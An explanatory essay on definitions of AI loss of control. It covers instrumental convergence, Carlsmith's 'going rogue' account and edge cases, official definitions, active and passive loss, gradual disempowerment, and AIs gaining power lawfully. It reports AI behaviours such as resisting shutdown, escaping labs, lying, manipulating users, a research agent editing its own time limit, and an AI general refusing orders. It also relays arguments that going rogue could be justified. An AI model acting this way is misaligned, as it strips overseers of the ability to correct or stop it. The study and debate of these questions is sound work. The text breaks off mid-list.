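# Partial loss of control over AI, deliberate deployment of power-seeking AI, and cases of unclear intent

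## What loss of control means, and four cases that strain it

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), "loss of control" generally means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Most people who use the phrase are thinking of AI systems gaining power that nobody meant them to have and that humans cannot take back. Some events fit that description only partly. An AI may escape control in only one part of the world, a person may deliberately build an AI to seize power, or nobody may be able to say what the people in charge wanted. Writers and official bodies disagree about whether such events count as losses of control, and the disagreement affects safety work, incident reporting and law.

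### Agents and the people behind them

An AI agent is, very roughly, an AI system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals (the working definition in Tarsney (2025), *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is not much of an agent while it only answers questions. It becomes part of one when a developer wraps it in software that takes a goal from a person in ordinary words, has the model plan how to achieve it, carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in.

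80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* argues that it makes sense to say a self-driving car has the goal of reaching its destination, as long as this helps us predict what the car will do. The arguments about power need "goal" only in this practical sense, so they don't depend on whether such a system really has goals.

Every agent has a designer who builds and trains the AI, an operator who runs it for some purpose, and a user who gives it tasks. A company may train a model, a bank may run it to process payments, and a clerk at the bank may type the instructions. A hobbyist may do all three. Much of the literature names only two of these roles. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), writes of users and designers. Shah, Irpan and colleagues, in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025),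 write of users and developers. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, here AI that matches the best human performers across a wide range of mental tasks.) Leaving out the operator matters whenever the bank wants something that neither the clerk nor the designer wants.

### Why an agent might seek power

Power-seeking is AI behaviour that gains or keeps resources, access, influence or freedom from correction. Carlsmith's examples include resisting shutdown, trying to escape from an operating environment, misrepresenting motives or capabilities, manipulating users, and harming people as a means to power. Power-seeking can also be quite small in scale. 80,000 Hours cites an automated scientific research system that tried to edit the code limiting its running time.

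The usual explanation is called instrumental convergence. Someone driving to another city needs fuel, whatever the reason for the trip. Similarly, an AI with almost any goal will get further if it keeps running, if nobody rewrites its goals, and if it has more money and computing power. Most final goals, including those unrelated to power, would therefore give an agent some reason to seek power.

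Tarsney makes the idea precise by representing our ignorance of an agent's goals as a utility function (a score for each possible outcome) drawn at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He then asks whether an agent with such a function would more likely than not pursue the thing in question. Power meets this test in some choices. In the simplest case, an option that keeps open everything another option does, and more, can never be worse for the agent. But when each of two options keeps open outcomes that the other rules out, we often cannot rank them by power without knowing what the agent wants, so the theory gives no prediction about its choice.

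Thorstad (2026) raises a sharper objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that many agents will actually pursue it, and from the much stronger claim that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He finds that the leading arguments do not establish the strongest claim. Money would serve many of his own goals, he points out, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. As evidence that language models grasp such competing considerations, he asked GPT-4o to imagine itself as a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. An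 answer in a chat is weak evidence of how an agent behaves when it can act, but the logical point about the bank holds without it.

In the second essay of his series Carlsmith largely grants that point, and says his own earlier work left the idea too vague. An incentive to seek power is not yet a decision to seek it. His illustration is an employee who thinks about hacking her company's payment system. She puts her chance of success at about even, and success means roughly $10 million and a life on the run. Four quantities matter: how content she is with her job as it stands (*S*), how much she wants the money in those circumstances (*A*, for ambition), how much she minds the lying and stealing on the way (*I*, for inhibition), and how much she dreads failure (*F*). Carlsmith draws the choice as a diagram. Written as a rough inequality, with *p* for the chance of success, theft is rational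 for her only if

*p* × (*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*) × *F* > *S*

Most employees do not steal. If an employee has an even chance of getting away with a theft, it is worthwhile to her only if the value of the money, minus her distaste for stealing, exceeds her dread of failure plus twice the value of carrying on as before.

An AI that could easily take over the world by many different routes would be almost certain to succeed, so it would have little reason to fear failure. It could also choose the route it minded least, which would weaken its inhibitions. Its decision would then depend only on whether it would rather have the power than not. Using a formal approach, Tarsney likewise concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The case for expecting unprompted power-seeking is therefore strongest for very powerful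 systems, while for weaker ones it depends on their particular motives and opportunities.

All of this concerns agents whose makers did not ask for power-seeking. Someone who wants an AI to seek power can try to train or instruct it to do so, without relying on instrumental convergence.

### The standard case

In the scenario most writers have in mind, AIs seek power that neither their users nor their designers intended them to seek. Carlsmith calls this "going rogue". The AIs do this on a large scale, and humans and any AIs that still behave well fail to correct the problem. The rogue AIs end up with more power than anyone else on Earth, and people are either dead or have little influence.

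Humans could lose control in this scenario without any coordination among the AIs. Many AIs with different aims could escape control separately and go on fighting and trading among themselves. Carlsmith compares this to the way humans became the dominant species, since no single group of people coordinated that takeover and no single group rules the world now. The scenario also allows for a range of starting points. At one extreme, an AI escapes from a high-security laboratory where researchers only run safety tests on it. At the other, people have already voluntarily handed AIs control of companies, courts and armies, and the AIs then turn on them.

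The case is standard because it is flagrant. It mostly involves violence or threats against people, open breaches of moral and legal norms, or manipulation that hardly anyone would defend. Almost everyone watching would see, without needing a definition, that something had gone horribly wrong.

### Accident and misuse

People who write about AI risk have usually sorted harms by whether somebody wanted them. They call it misuse when a person sets out to do harm with an AI, and an accident when the system fails and does harm that nobody wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in GovAI's *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described this as how analysts had worked so far, and pointed to dangers that fit neither category, such as AI's effect on the stability of nuclear deterrence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, still uses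 this division. It lists cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability.

Shah and colleagues define the categories more carefully. Misuse is a user intentionally instructing an AI to cause harm against the developer's intent, while misalignment is an AI knowingly causing harm against that intent. A mistake is harm that the AI did not know it would cause. Structural risks arise between many people, organisations and systems, with no single one at fault. Shah and colleagues separate these risks because the remedies differ. A developer can counter a hostile user by restricting access, monitoring use and guarding the model from theft. Countering an AI with bad aims requires better oversight during training, and security that treats the AI as an untrusted insider.

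The remedies can conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI (making its goals match ours) plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do terrible things. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

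Every version of the division assumes that somebody's intention is known. Rob Bensinger put the idea most plainly in a discussion under *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (Krueger, 2023; "x-risk" means existential risk): the AI does something sufficiently bad, and the developers either intended it or did not. This division works as long as one can tell whether they intended it.

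Krueger objects to calling a disaster an accident when developers did not want it but saw it coming and continued anyway. He argues that a known side effect is not an accident, and that the word makes an obvious danger sound like bad luck. Several commenters replied, correctly, that people are often blamed for accidents, and much of the disagreement is about the word. But it shows that "did not intend" covers everything from blameless surprise to recklessness. Bensinger raised a harder example, a would-be dictator who builds an AI to seize power and fails to make it obey him. Bensinger would call this an accident, because what the man wanted makes no difference to how events turn out. One could equally call it misuse whether or not the AI obeys, because the man built it to enslave a country.

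Another gap appears when the developer intends the harm. As Shah and colleagues word it, a harmful act is misuse or misalignment only if it goes against the developer's intent, so when a malicious developer's AI works as planned, the resulting harm is neither. They do not claim their list of categories is complete, and they say real events will often mix them.

### Four test cases

Carlsmith discusses situations like these in an appendix on edge cases. Four of them, some with minor details added, are good tests for any definition of loss of control.

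1. Rogue AIs gain control of a fraction of the world's resources. They hold that fraction and no more, and humans keep the rest.
2. A doomsday cult designs an AI to destroy the world and releases it. The AI sets about doing what the cult built it to do.
3. A dictator puts an AI general in command of his army and orders it to conquer a neighbouring country, which it does. When he asks for the army back, the AI refuses.
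4. A developer writes a model specification, a document in which it states how its AI should behave. Read to the letter, the document implies that the AI should lie about its own safety-relevant properties if it thinks a terrorist is questioning it, a situation the authors never imagined. The AI finds itself in that situation and lies.

These cases raise three separate questions: how much control humans have lost, whether a responsible human intended the loss, and whether anyone can take control back. The standard case doesn't require separating them, because the loss is total, unintended and irreversible. In the test cases, some answers match the standard case and others don't, or the questions can't be answered.

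| Case | How much control have humans lost? | Did a responsible human intend it? | Can anyone take control back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs with a fraction of the world | Part of the world's resources | No | Not stated |
| Doomsday cult | Possibly everything, if the AI succeeds | Yes | Not stated; the cult may not wish to |
| AI general | An army and a conquered country | The conquest yes, the refusal no | Not by the dictator's order; perhaps by other means |
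| Unforeseen situation | Little: one lie, though about safety | The authors never considered it | Probably, if the developer finds out |

The amount of control lost and the chance of regaining it can vary separately, though they are easy to confuse because large losses tend to last. Carlsmith contrasts an AI that could tamper with its own training to protect its values, but could not escape or take over, with one whose escape would carry a real chance of an irreparable outcome. But AIs might also hold a single island forever, or disable a continent's power grids for an afternoon. Intention varies independently of both. The cult's AI could do the same damage as an AI that turned on well-meaning designers, and the two might look alike from the outside.

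The main definitions of loss of control differ in how they rank these questions. Carlsmith puts intention first. Official definitions put more weight on whether control can be regained. For example, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises the 2026 safety report's definition as AI operating beyond anyone's control, with control costly or even impossible to regain. Some researchers treat loss of control as a matter of degree, measured by how much harm an event does and how long it lasts. Others think the most important question is a fourth one, whether any human or machine has gained power illegitimately.

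## The view that intention decides

Carlsmith bases his account of loss of control on the idea of an AI "going rogue". An AI counts as rogue when it seeks power in problematic ways and neither its user nor its designer intended this.

Carlsmith explains the first condition with an open-ended list of behaviours. Besides resisting shutdown and the other examples above, it includes ignoring human instructions, manipulating training, seeking unauthorised resources, and helping other AIs that do any of these things. An example in Carlsmith's earlier report, *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (2021), shows what this condition leaves out. An AI runs an electrical grid that should supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to cut off one of them during certain storms. The damage is unintended and may be serious, but the AI has not tried to gain or keep power. It would be seeking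 power if it hacked into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted engineers who tried to take it off the grid.

The second condition excludes AIs that seek power because somebody wanted them to. As Carlsmith words it, the behaviour is not rogue if either the user or the designer intended it. The wishes of anyone else, including the people the AI harms, make no difference.

Carlsmith uses "loss of control" only for the extreme case of rogue behaviour, in which rogue AIs end up dominant. Humans could therefore lose all influence over their civilisation without any "loss of control" in his sense, as long as no AI went rogue. He is concerned with whether power is held by rogue AIs or by anyone else, including AIs that no human controls but that have not gone rogue. The term fits this definition a little awkwardly. He prefers it to "AI takeover" partly because it draws attention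 to the humans who lose power, but his definition depends on what the AIs did to get that power.

### Power given and power grabbed

Rogue AIs may not have seized all the power they end up with. Carlsmith arranges loss-of-control scenarios on a spectrum, according to how much of their power the AIs received without any rogue behaviour and how much they took through it. He credits the idea to Ben Chang. The laboratory escape is near the end where AIs take most of their power, and the revolt of AIs that already run companies, courts and armies is near the end where they have already received most of it.

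The position on the spectrum matters because power that people hand over makes later rogue behaviour more effective. An AI that does most of a laboratory's computer security work can sabotage that security more easily, and AIs that run the army and the police are well placed to coerce people. Handing over power can therefore be a large step towards losing control, but Carlsmith does not count the handover itself as a loss of control.

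Carlsmith counts a transfer of power as voluntary only if the AIs did not manipulate or coerce people into it. People might hand over power because it is useful, as when a company appoints an AI as chief executive or a city starts using robots as police. They might also do so because they believe that AIs are moral patients, beings whose interests count morally for their own sake, and so deserve protection, property or a part in politics. AIs could end up running civilisation in this way without ever going rogue. Carlsmith grants that this could turn out badly, but he thinks people working on alignment have been too interested in preventing such outcomes, and have conflated stopping AIs from seeking power in unintended ways with making sure that things go well if AIs do hold power. In 2021 he similarly wrote that he was not assuming humans should always keep power, but wanted to avoid disempowerment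 "imposed on us" by systems we had lost control over.

At the far end of the spectrum, Carlsmith's definition gives a strange answer about when control was lost. Suppose a country has voluntarily given AIs its courts, companies and army, and could not take them back if the AIs objected. The AIs do as people ask for twenty years, then refuse an order. Under Carlsmith's definition, humans lose control when the AIs refuse. Someone who cares mainly about whether humans could take control back would say they lost it at the handover.

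### The verdicts on the four cases

The AIs that hold a fraction of the world's resources have gone rogue, but Carlsmith does not call the result a full loss of control. He doesn't say how large the fraction would have to be. In a 2024 comment, he defined a takeover as AIs ending up with most of the power or resources, and added that it could still be a takeover even if humans kept a small share and lived well. The exact threshold matters little to him, because whatever he says about preventing rogue behaviour applies equally to the loss of the fraction. In his 2021 argument, he first considered unintended power-seeking that does more than a trillion dollars of damage in total, and then, as a separate step, asked whether it would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly everyone.

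Under Carlsmith's definition, the doomsday cult's AI has not gone rogue, even though he says it behaves just as a rogue AI might. The cult wanted it to destroy the world, so the second condition is not met. The definition does not cover whether the cult still controls the AI after releasing it.

Carlsmith writes that the AI general's invasion is not necessarily rogue if the dictator intended this sort of power-seeking. The dictator need not have foreseen every manoeuvre. The 2021 report gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, whose designers could not foresee each of its moves but did intend, at a higher level, for it to play well. The general goes rogue once it ignores the dictator's instructions or refuses to return the army.

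The general can be rogue without having acted wrongly. In a second appendix, Carlsmith says that some AIs might be justified in going rogue, even by the standards of human morality, and that the future might go better under a rogue AI with good values than under a human dictator. If the general kept the army to free the conquered country, it would still be rogue by Carlsmith's definition. He assumes only that it is good, on balance, for humans to know how to prevent rogue behaviour, and he leaves open which kinds of control over AIs are permissible.

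He reaches no verdict on the AI that lies to a suspected terrorist because its model specification implies that it should. He compares the difficulty to asking what the founders of the United States intended their constitution to imply about a technology they never imagined. In a more extreme version, where the letter of the specification implies that the AI should start killing all humans, he is confident that its authors did not intend this, because they would have rejected it had they thought of it. He mainly wants to prevent behaviour that users or designers would have strongly rejected after a little reflection, and he thinks that preventing it is often enough for his purposes.

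### What "intended" meant in 2021

Carlsmith's 2021 definition was narrower than his current one in one respect and broader in another. He defined misaligned power-seeking as an AI actively trying to gain and keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives.

The part about objectives separated bad aims from incompetence. An AI whose designer wants it to make money on the stock market may lose money because it misjudged a share price. Nobody intended the loss, but the AI was trying to do what its designer wanted. Carlsmith compared misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation. The 2025 definition of going rogue does not mention objectives, but its list of behaviours presumably rules out most of the same cases, since an AI is unlikely to manipulate its users or escape from a laboratory through incompetence.

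The other change was to count the user's intentions as well. Under the 2021 wording, only the designers' intentions counted. If a criminal got hold of a company's AI and used it to try to seize power, the designers would not have intended this, so one could argue that the AI was misaligned. Under the 2025 wording, the criminal is a user who intended it, so the AI has not gone rogue.

A footnote in the 2021 report also considered designers who think an AI is quite likely to seek power, wish that it wouldn't, and release it anyway. Carlsmith called the resulting behaviour unintended, but he admitted that this was not particularly principled and doubted that anyone would find a principled way to draw the line. Releasing an AI in this way is the kind of recklessness that Krueger did not want people to call an accident. If the behaviour is called unintended, a reckless company and a doomsday cult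 could be equally sure that their AIs would try to take over the world, but only the company's AI would be rogue.

In the same footnote, Carlsmith anticipated the problem of the model specification. He wrote that there may be no answer to whether a robot's designers intended it to react in a certain way to an asteroid impact, because they never designed it with asteroids in mind. In such cases he suggested asking whether the behaviour "would be unwanted", which is close to what he says in 2025 about an AI that kills everyone. He did not want to replace "unintended" with "unwanted" everywhere, because people also do not want their AIs to be mediocre at computer games, which is a failure of ability.

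These choices determine what his forecasts cover. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from misaligned power-seeking at about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Both figures cover only power-seeking that designers did not intend, so they exclude a case in which a cult destroys the world with an obedient AI.

### Why unintended power-seeking might need its own category

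Drawing the line at intention makes most sense as a way of isolating the technical problem of getting a very capable agent to do what its builders want. A hospital, an army and a tyrant could all have this problem. In the 2021 report, Carlsmith treats it as one part of the much broader challenge of making AI go well, and he notes that the designers' own intentions may be bad. But good intentions will not help much if nobody can make AIs behave as intended.

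The problem has its own remedies, which Carlsmith divides into controlling an AI's objectives, its capabilities and its circumstances. A developer can control an AI's circumstances by removing options, for example by keeping it on a computer without internet access so that it cannot carry out certain kinds of hacking. A developer can also change its incentives. An AI that could impersonate a human may refrain if it expects to be caught and being caught would set back its goals. Carlsmith points out that people already rely on such methods with one another. He can safely hire a contractor, Bob, who only wants money for himself, because he pays Bob for the work, keeps him away from the company's bank account, and can count on the law to deter theft. He adds that this would stop working if Bob were much better at hacking or at avoiding detection.

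All these measures assume that the person in charge of the AI wants it not to seek power. The cult has no reason to disconnect its AI from the internet. To stop the cult, other people would have to keep it from getting a powerful AI, or defend themselves against the one it releases.

The difference also affects what it is wise to share. Carlsmith argues that nearly every actor has basic reasons to avoid losing control, so giving an incautious developer better evidence of the risks or better safety techniques may make it safer. This seems right for a merely careless developer, but doing the same for the cult could be disastrous, because a technique that makes an AI follow its designer's intentions more reliably would help the cult's AI carry out the plan.

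These are good reasons for whoever builds or runs an AI to treat unintended power-seeking separately, but they are much weaker for everyone else. If an AI attacks a company's servers, the company has to detect the attack, shut the AI out and repair the damage, and it may never learn whether the AI's designer wanted the attack. The designer's intentions might matter later, for instance to a court or to whoever tries to prevent the next attack, but the immediate defence is largely the same.

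Carlsmith accepts that the problem he defines is only part of what could go wrong. By his definition, people could have solved the alignment problem even if a totalitarian regime used superintelligent AI mainly for bad ends. When a reader asked about this, he confirmed that he had worded the definition to allow for misuse. Calling the cult's AI "not rogue" therefore does not mean that the cult's use of it is safe.

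### How much the blurred edges matter

Carlsmith knows that his central terms are vague. His definition relies on manipulation as well as intention, and it is often hard to say whether an AI manipulated someone or persuaded them legitimately but very powerfully. He replies that the flagrant cases are clear and that preventing those would achieve a great deal. He adds that borderline cases tend to matter less, because a borderline case of manipulation may be borderline partly by being less obviously bad in the way that manipulation is bad.

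The second reply works better for manipulation than for intention. Manipulation is bad because of what it does to people, so a weaker form of it will often do less harm. But an intention can be unclear for reasons unrelated to the harm. For example, the people who wrote a specification may have failed to imagine a situation, which could be trivial or could be the outbreak of a war.

Carlsmith could answer that high stakes usually make the intention clearer. The specification's writers might disagree about whether the AI should lie to a terrorist, but they would not disagree about whether it should kill everyone. This seems right where the harm is obvious, but it helps less where the stakes are enormous and reasonable people would still disagree about what the AI should do. An example is whether an AI that runs part of a country's defences should obey an order to stand down when it has some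 evidence that the order is forged.

Persuasion can have enormous stakes too. In an exchange on the page *All of Matthew Barnett's Comments + Replies*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, gives what he calls an extreme example, in which AIs invent an ideology as contagious as communism and Christianity combined. People come to worship the AIs and willingly starve so that the robot economy can grow. Most people would probably say the AIs had manipulated their worshippers. But the worshippers would deny it, and if the AIs had used only arguments they sincerely believed, it would be hard to say exactly what made their persuasion manipulative.

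Carlsmith concedes that further thought might turn up borderline cases with real, perhaps even existential, stakes. He thinks people could handle these in one of two ways. They could work out in advance what behaviour they want, for instance by deciding more precisely which kinds of persuasion are manipulative, or they could build AIs that are able and motivated to reflect as we would have done and so arrive at the right answer. He expects that adequate alignment will in any case require AIs that can extend human concepts in ways we would endorse, though not without limit. But the second option relies on an AI to judge whether its own power-seeking is the kind its designers would have accepted, and an AI with a hidden wish for power would have a motive to judge in its own favour.

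### AIs that gain power lawfully

In 2024 Carlsmith posted an earlier version of the essay as a set of notes, and a commenter described a case that is harder for his view than the cult or the general. In this case, people grant AIs legal rights, the AIs become part of society, and humans survive and thrive. The AIs can hold any office and write new laws, and they gradually and lawfully acquire the vast majority of the wealth, political power and social status. They are sentient and extremely competent, most of them have strange, alien goals, and most humans regard them as people. Many humans upload their minds onto computers and often stop calling themselves human. The commenter asked whether this was an AI takeover, whether the AIs were aligned, whether humans were disempowered, and whether the outcome was good or bad.

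Carlsmith wrote the reply and addressed the commenter, very probably Matthew Barnett, as Matthew. Barnett had drawn a similar distinction between violent and lawful takeover in a July 2024 comment on Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024).

Carlsmith answered that he would also need to know how much of the power belonged to the uploaded humans and what the alien goals led to. The uploaded humans' share mattered because he did not count minds directly descended from human ones as AIs for this purpose. If the other AIs held most of the power, he would call the outcome a takeover and say that humans had been disempowered. He called a takeover bad if the AIs strongly violated current human norms of cooperation, for example by violence or lawbreaking, or if the resulting future had very little value. The AIs in the story had broken no such norms, but if their goals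 led to a nearly worthless future, he would still call the takeover bad and the AIs misaligned.

He was not fully settled on this answer, and wrote that the comments were pushing him towards focusing only on "uncooperative" takeovers. The AIs in the story would then count as aligned, and nobody would have to judge the value of their goals first.

The 2025 essay takes roughly this view. It doesn't count voluntary transfers of power as loss of control, and a footnote gives law-abiding AI citizens as an example of AIs that are neither rogue nor under human control. On this view, if the AIs in the story never go rogue, humans have not lost control, however the story ends.

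But intention alone does not produce this verdict. Suppose a firm builds an AI to keep its accounts, a new law later frees the AI, and over thirty years it buys up half a city. Neither its designer nor any user intended that. The AI avoids counting as rogue only because buying property legally is not problematic in the way the behaviours on Carlsmith's list are. His appendix gives a looser definition, power-seeking that users or designers did not intend, under which the AI would be rogue. Conversely, the cult's AI is as uncooperative as it could be, yet it does exactly what its designers intended. So the view needs an account of which ways of gaining power are acceptable, as well as an account of intention.

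Barnett gives a reason to think that AIs would often prefer to gain power lawfully. Taking over the world by force has drawbacks, and he argues that as it becomes easier, its advantages over a compromise may shrink as well. An AI might calculate that conquest would leave it slightly worse off, and decide against it. It could still have alien goals, but it would pursue them through trade and politics. If most misaligned AIs were like this, the intention view would leave out the most common way for them to gain power.

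Some writers also want to create the conditions in which the story begins. On the AXRP podcast episode *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib proposes that AIs whose goals only partly match ours should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who unreasonably interfere with these rights. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law-review article on the same subject, starts from the fear that humans and misaligned AIs will compete as hostile nations do, perhaps violently. In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett argues that legal freedoms would give AIs less reason to deceive us. If these proposals worked, there would be fewer rogue AIs, but AIs might still end up owning most of the world. Carlsmith's definition would count that outcome as avoiding a loss of control. Barnett might not object to it, since in *The moral argument for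 giving AIs autonomy* (2025) he questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be our main goal.

Kokotajlo objected to Barnett that "lawful and peaceful" does not mean "voluntary". He imagines AIs that bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution or, if bribery is illegal, lobby for legalisation by some permitted method. The AIs then cover the ocean floor with self-replicating factories, which boil the oceans and kill nearly everyone as a side effect. Carlsmith could fairly easily call these AIs rogue, because his list of behaviours is open-ended and almost any designer would have rejected the plan on hearing of it. The AI that buys half a city is harder for him to classify, because its designer, if asked in advance, might well have had no objection to any single purchase.

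## The view that the possibility of regaining control decides

Most official definitions of loss of control are based on whether people can still direct or stop an AI, and some also include how hard it would be to get that ability back. They do not mention the designer's wishes, so the AI that buys half a city is easier to classify, because nobody has to work out what its designer would have thought of each purchase.

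### The official definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI systems that operate "outside of anyone's control", where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Both conditions must hold for a case to count as loss of control. An AI that nobody controls for an afternoon doesn't count if a technician can easily switch it off, and neither does an AI that would be very hard to stop but still follows somebody's instructions.

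The 2025 edition worded the second condition differently. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, quote it as requiring "no clear path to regaining control". Whether a path is clear depends partly on what people know. Suppose an AI copies itself onto servers that nobody can find for a week, and an engineer then discovers a command that deletes every copy. There was no clear path back during that week, yet regaining control turned out to be easy. Now suppose the only remedy is to switch off every data centre in a country. That path is clear but extremely costly. The first event fits the older wording better, and the second fits the newer one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the older phrase.

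*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the newer wording for planning emergency responses, and bases its categories on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". One reason it gives is that the definition limits the term to catastrophic and existential risks. The definition doesn't quite do that, since people might be unable to regain control of something fairly harmless. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without making the internet collapse.

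The European Union's definition of loss of control has no condition about whether control can be regained. It appears in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which guides developers on complying with the EU's AI Act. Barrett and colleagues quote the Code as describing risks from humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", so losing any one of the three abilities is enough. The Code lists misalignment, deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible causes, but the definition doesn't require any of them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, loss of control is one of four risks that providers of the most capable models must always assess.

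Other organisations are also divided on this. The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction* allows that a loss of control may be local and reversible, as long as people can no longer effectively direct or contain what the system does. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes models departing so far from their authorised limits that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain bad outcomes. When Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared existing definitions for *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), it found the same split. Some definitions depended on reliable direction or oversight, and others on whether there was a clear way to regain control. Apollo itself recognised three degrees of loss.

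Scientists from China and elsewhere used still broader language at a 2025 meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that they called for red lines and for research into AI that is safe by design. Yicai Global's *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* describes their statement as a call to keep AI systems under human control. Almost everyone can accept that aim, but it doesn't specify which humans must have control.

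### What counts as directing an AI

"Reliably direct" could mean several things. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) borrows four kinds of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, an AI follows orders literally. Complete explicit control is impossible, because an AI cannot obey the order "Disobey my orders". Under implicit control, the AI uses common sense to interpret its orders. Under intention-based control, it works out what people probably want and does that. Under delegated control, it does what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for a command.

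Uuk and colleagues say control is lost when implicit or intention-based control fails, so that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. They also say that delegating decisions entirely to AIs would lead to a loss of control, because the AIs would no longer be following anyone's commands or intentions.

So these definitions still depend partly on intention. To tell whether people can direct an AI, we need some idea of what they want it to do. But it doesn't matter whether anyone, even its designer, wanted the AI to become impossible to direct, because nobody can direct it either way.

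### Active and passive loss

In an active loss of control, an AI behaves in ways that undermine human control, for example by disabling a monitoring system or copying itself to escape a shutdown. In a passive loss, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They may trust the AI too much, find its decisions too complicated to check, or fear that competitors will overtake them if they insist on checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is almost entirely about active loss and mentions passive loss only in a footnote.

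Uuk and colleagues correctly read the 2025 edition as saying that active loss of control can come from deliberate design choices as well as from unintended behaviour. Both editions say that an AI could undermine human control because somebody designed or instructed it to. The 2026 edition gives this as the first of two reasons why an AI might use its abilities against its overseers. The second is misalignment, which it calls the more common concern.

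According to the two editions, some people may want to cause harm, others may want to protect an AI from outside interference, and others may believe that humanity ought to hand over to superior machines. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 quotes a founder of modern machine learning who wrote that "we should not resist succession". The 2026 edition adds that people who grow attached to AI systems may try to free them from restrictions on ethical grounds. Neither edition says how many people have such motives.

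The 2025 edition also explains that, if technical and institutional safeguards are weak, one person with a sufficiently capable AI could instruct it to resist all interference and ignore any later requests. Even the person who gave the order could not then withdraw it. The report found little work on safeguards against this.

Research on the evidence for loss of control often leaves these cases out. Uuk and colleagues review only active loss that no human intended. They assess 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, such as self-preservation and strategic deception, and judge loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that there is evidence for it but the evidence has serious weaknesses, especially because most experiments are unlike real use. The studies cover systems available up to the middle of 2025. We also can't infer much from the result about an AI that somebody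 has trained to resist shutdown, because it wouldn't have to develop that tendency on its own.

The Singapore Consensus deals more directly with deliberate release, holding that humans could lose control by deciding to release highly autonomous agents. It points to two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as signs of what existing agents can do. Some agents have earned cryptocurrency to cover their own running costs. The document reports fears that such systems may become "goal-oriented invasive species in cyberspace". An agent that pays its own running costs is not yet beyond control, since somebody may still be able to close its accounts or shut down the computers it runs on. But its owner can't stop it by ceasing to pay, which is one of the simplest ways to stop an agent.

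Someone who releases an agent like this may want it to seize power, may want to see what happens, or may not have thought about it. On Carlsmith's view, we would have to find out which before we could say whether the agent had gone rogue. The Singapore Consensus requires us to know only whether anyone has a clear way to bring the agent back under control.

### Losing control by a series of sensible decisions

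Passive loss is harder still for a view that relies on intention, because every act that contributes to it may be intended. Suppose a bank lets an AI approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. The bank's reports to the regulator become too long for officials to read, so the regulator buys an AI to read them. Ministers then start using another AI to draft the rules, since only an AI can follow what the first two are doing. Everyone gets what they wanted, and no AI escapes, lies or resists an order. But after thirty years, no official understands the financial system well enough to change it, and nobody can switch off the AIs without stopping wages and food deliveries.

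This is an example of gradual disempowerment, an idea from Kulveit and colleagues (2025). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument that the economy, culture and the state could each stop serving human preferences because of the incentives acting on them, until people could no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has less reason to worry about what its citizens want.

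Carlsmith would not call this a loss of control if people handed over the power voluntarily and no AI went rogue. The Singapore Consensus explicitly counts it as one. Barrett and colleagues describe a related distinction between decisive loss, which is quick and obvious, and accumulative loss, in which weaknesses build up until an event triggers the final collapse.

The test of regaining control is awkward to apply here because going back gets a little harder every year, and it doesn't become extremely hard in any particular year. Dependence alone is not enough for loss of control. Most countries could not give up electricity without enormous suffering, but they have not lost control of their power grids, because they can still decide who gets electricity and at what price. Whether people have lost control in the banking example depends on whether they can still change what the AIs do. If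 the ministers could understand the rules and rewrite them, they would depend on the AIs without having lost control of them.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues think the discussion starts in the wrong place. It usually starts with whether humans control AI systems, but people care about having food, shelter, friends and so on. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals whose outcome isn't already settled, and to achieve them reliably. They point out that a farmer with an excellent harvest who can't cook will still go hungry.

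They give four requirements for being in control, which a town's water supply can illustrate.

1. The town must be able to set goals and change them. It loses this ability if the council can no longer agree on anything, or if it cannot abandon a plan that has failed.
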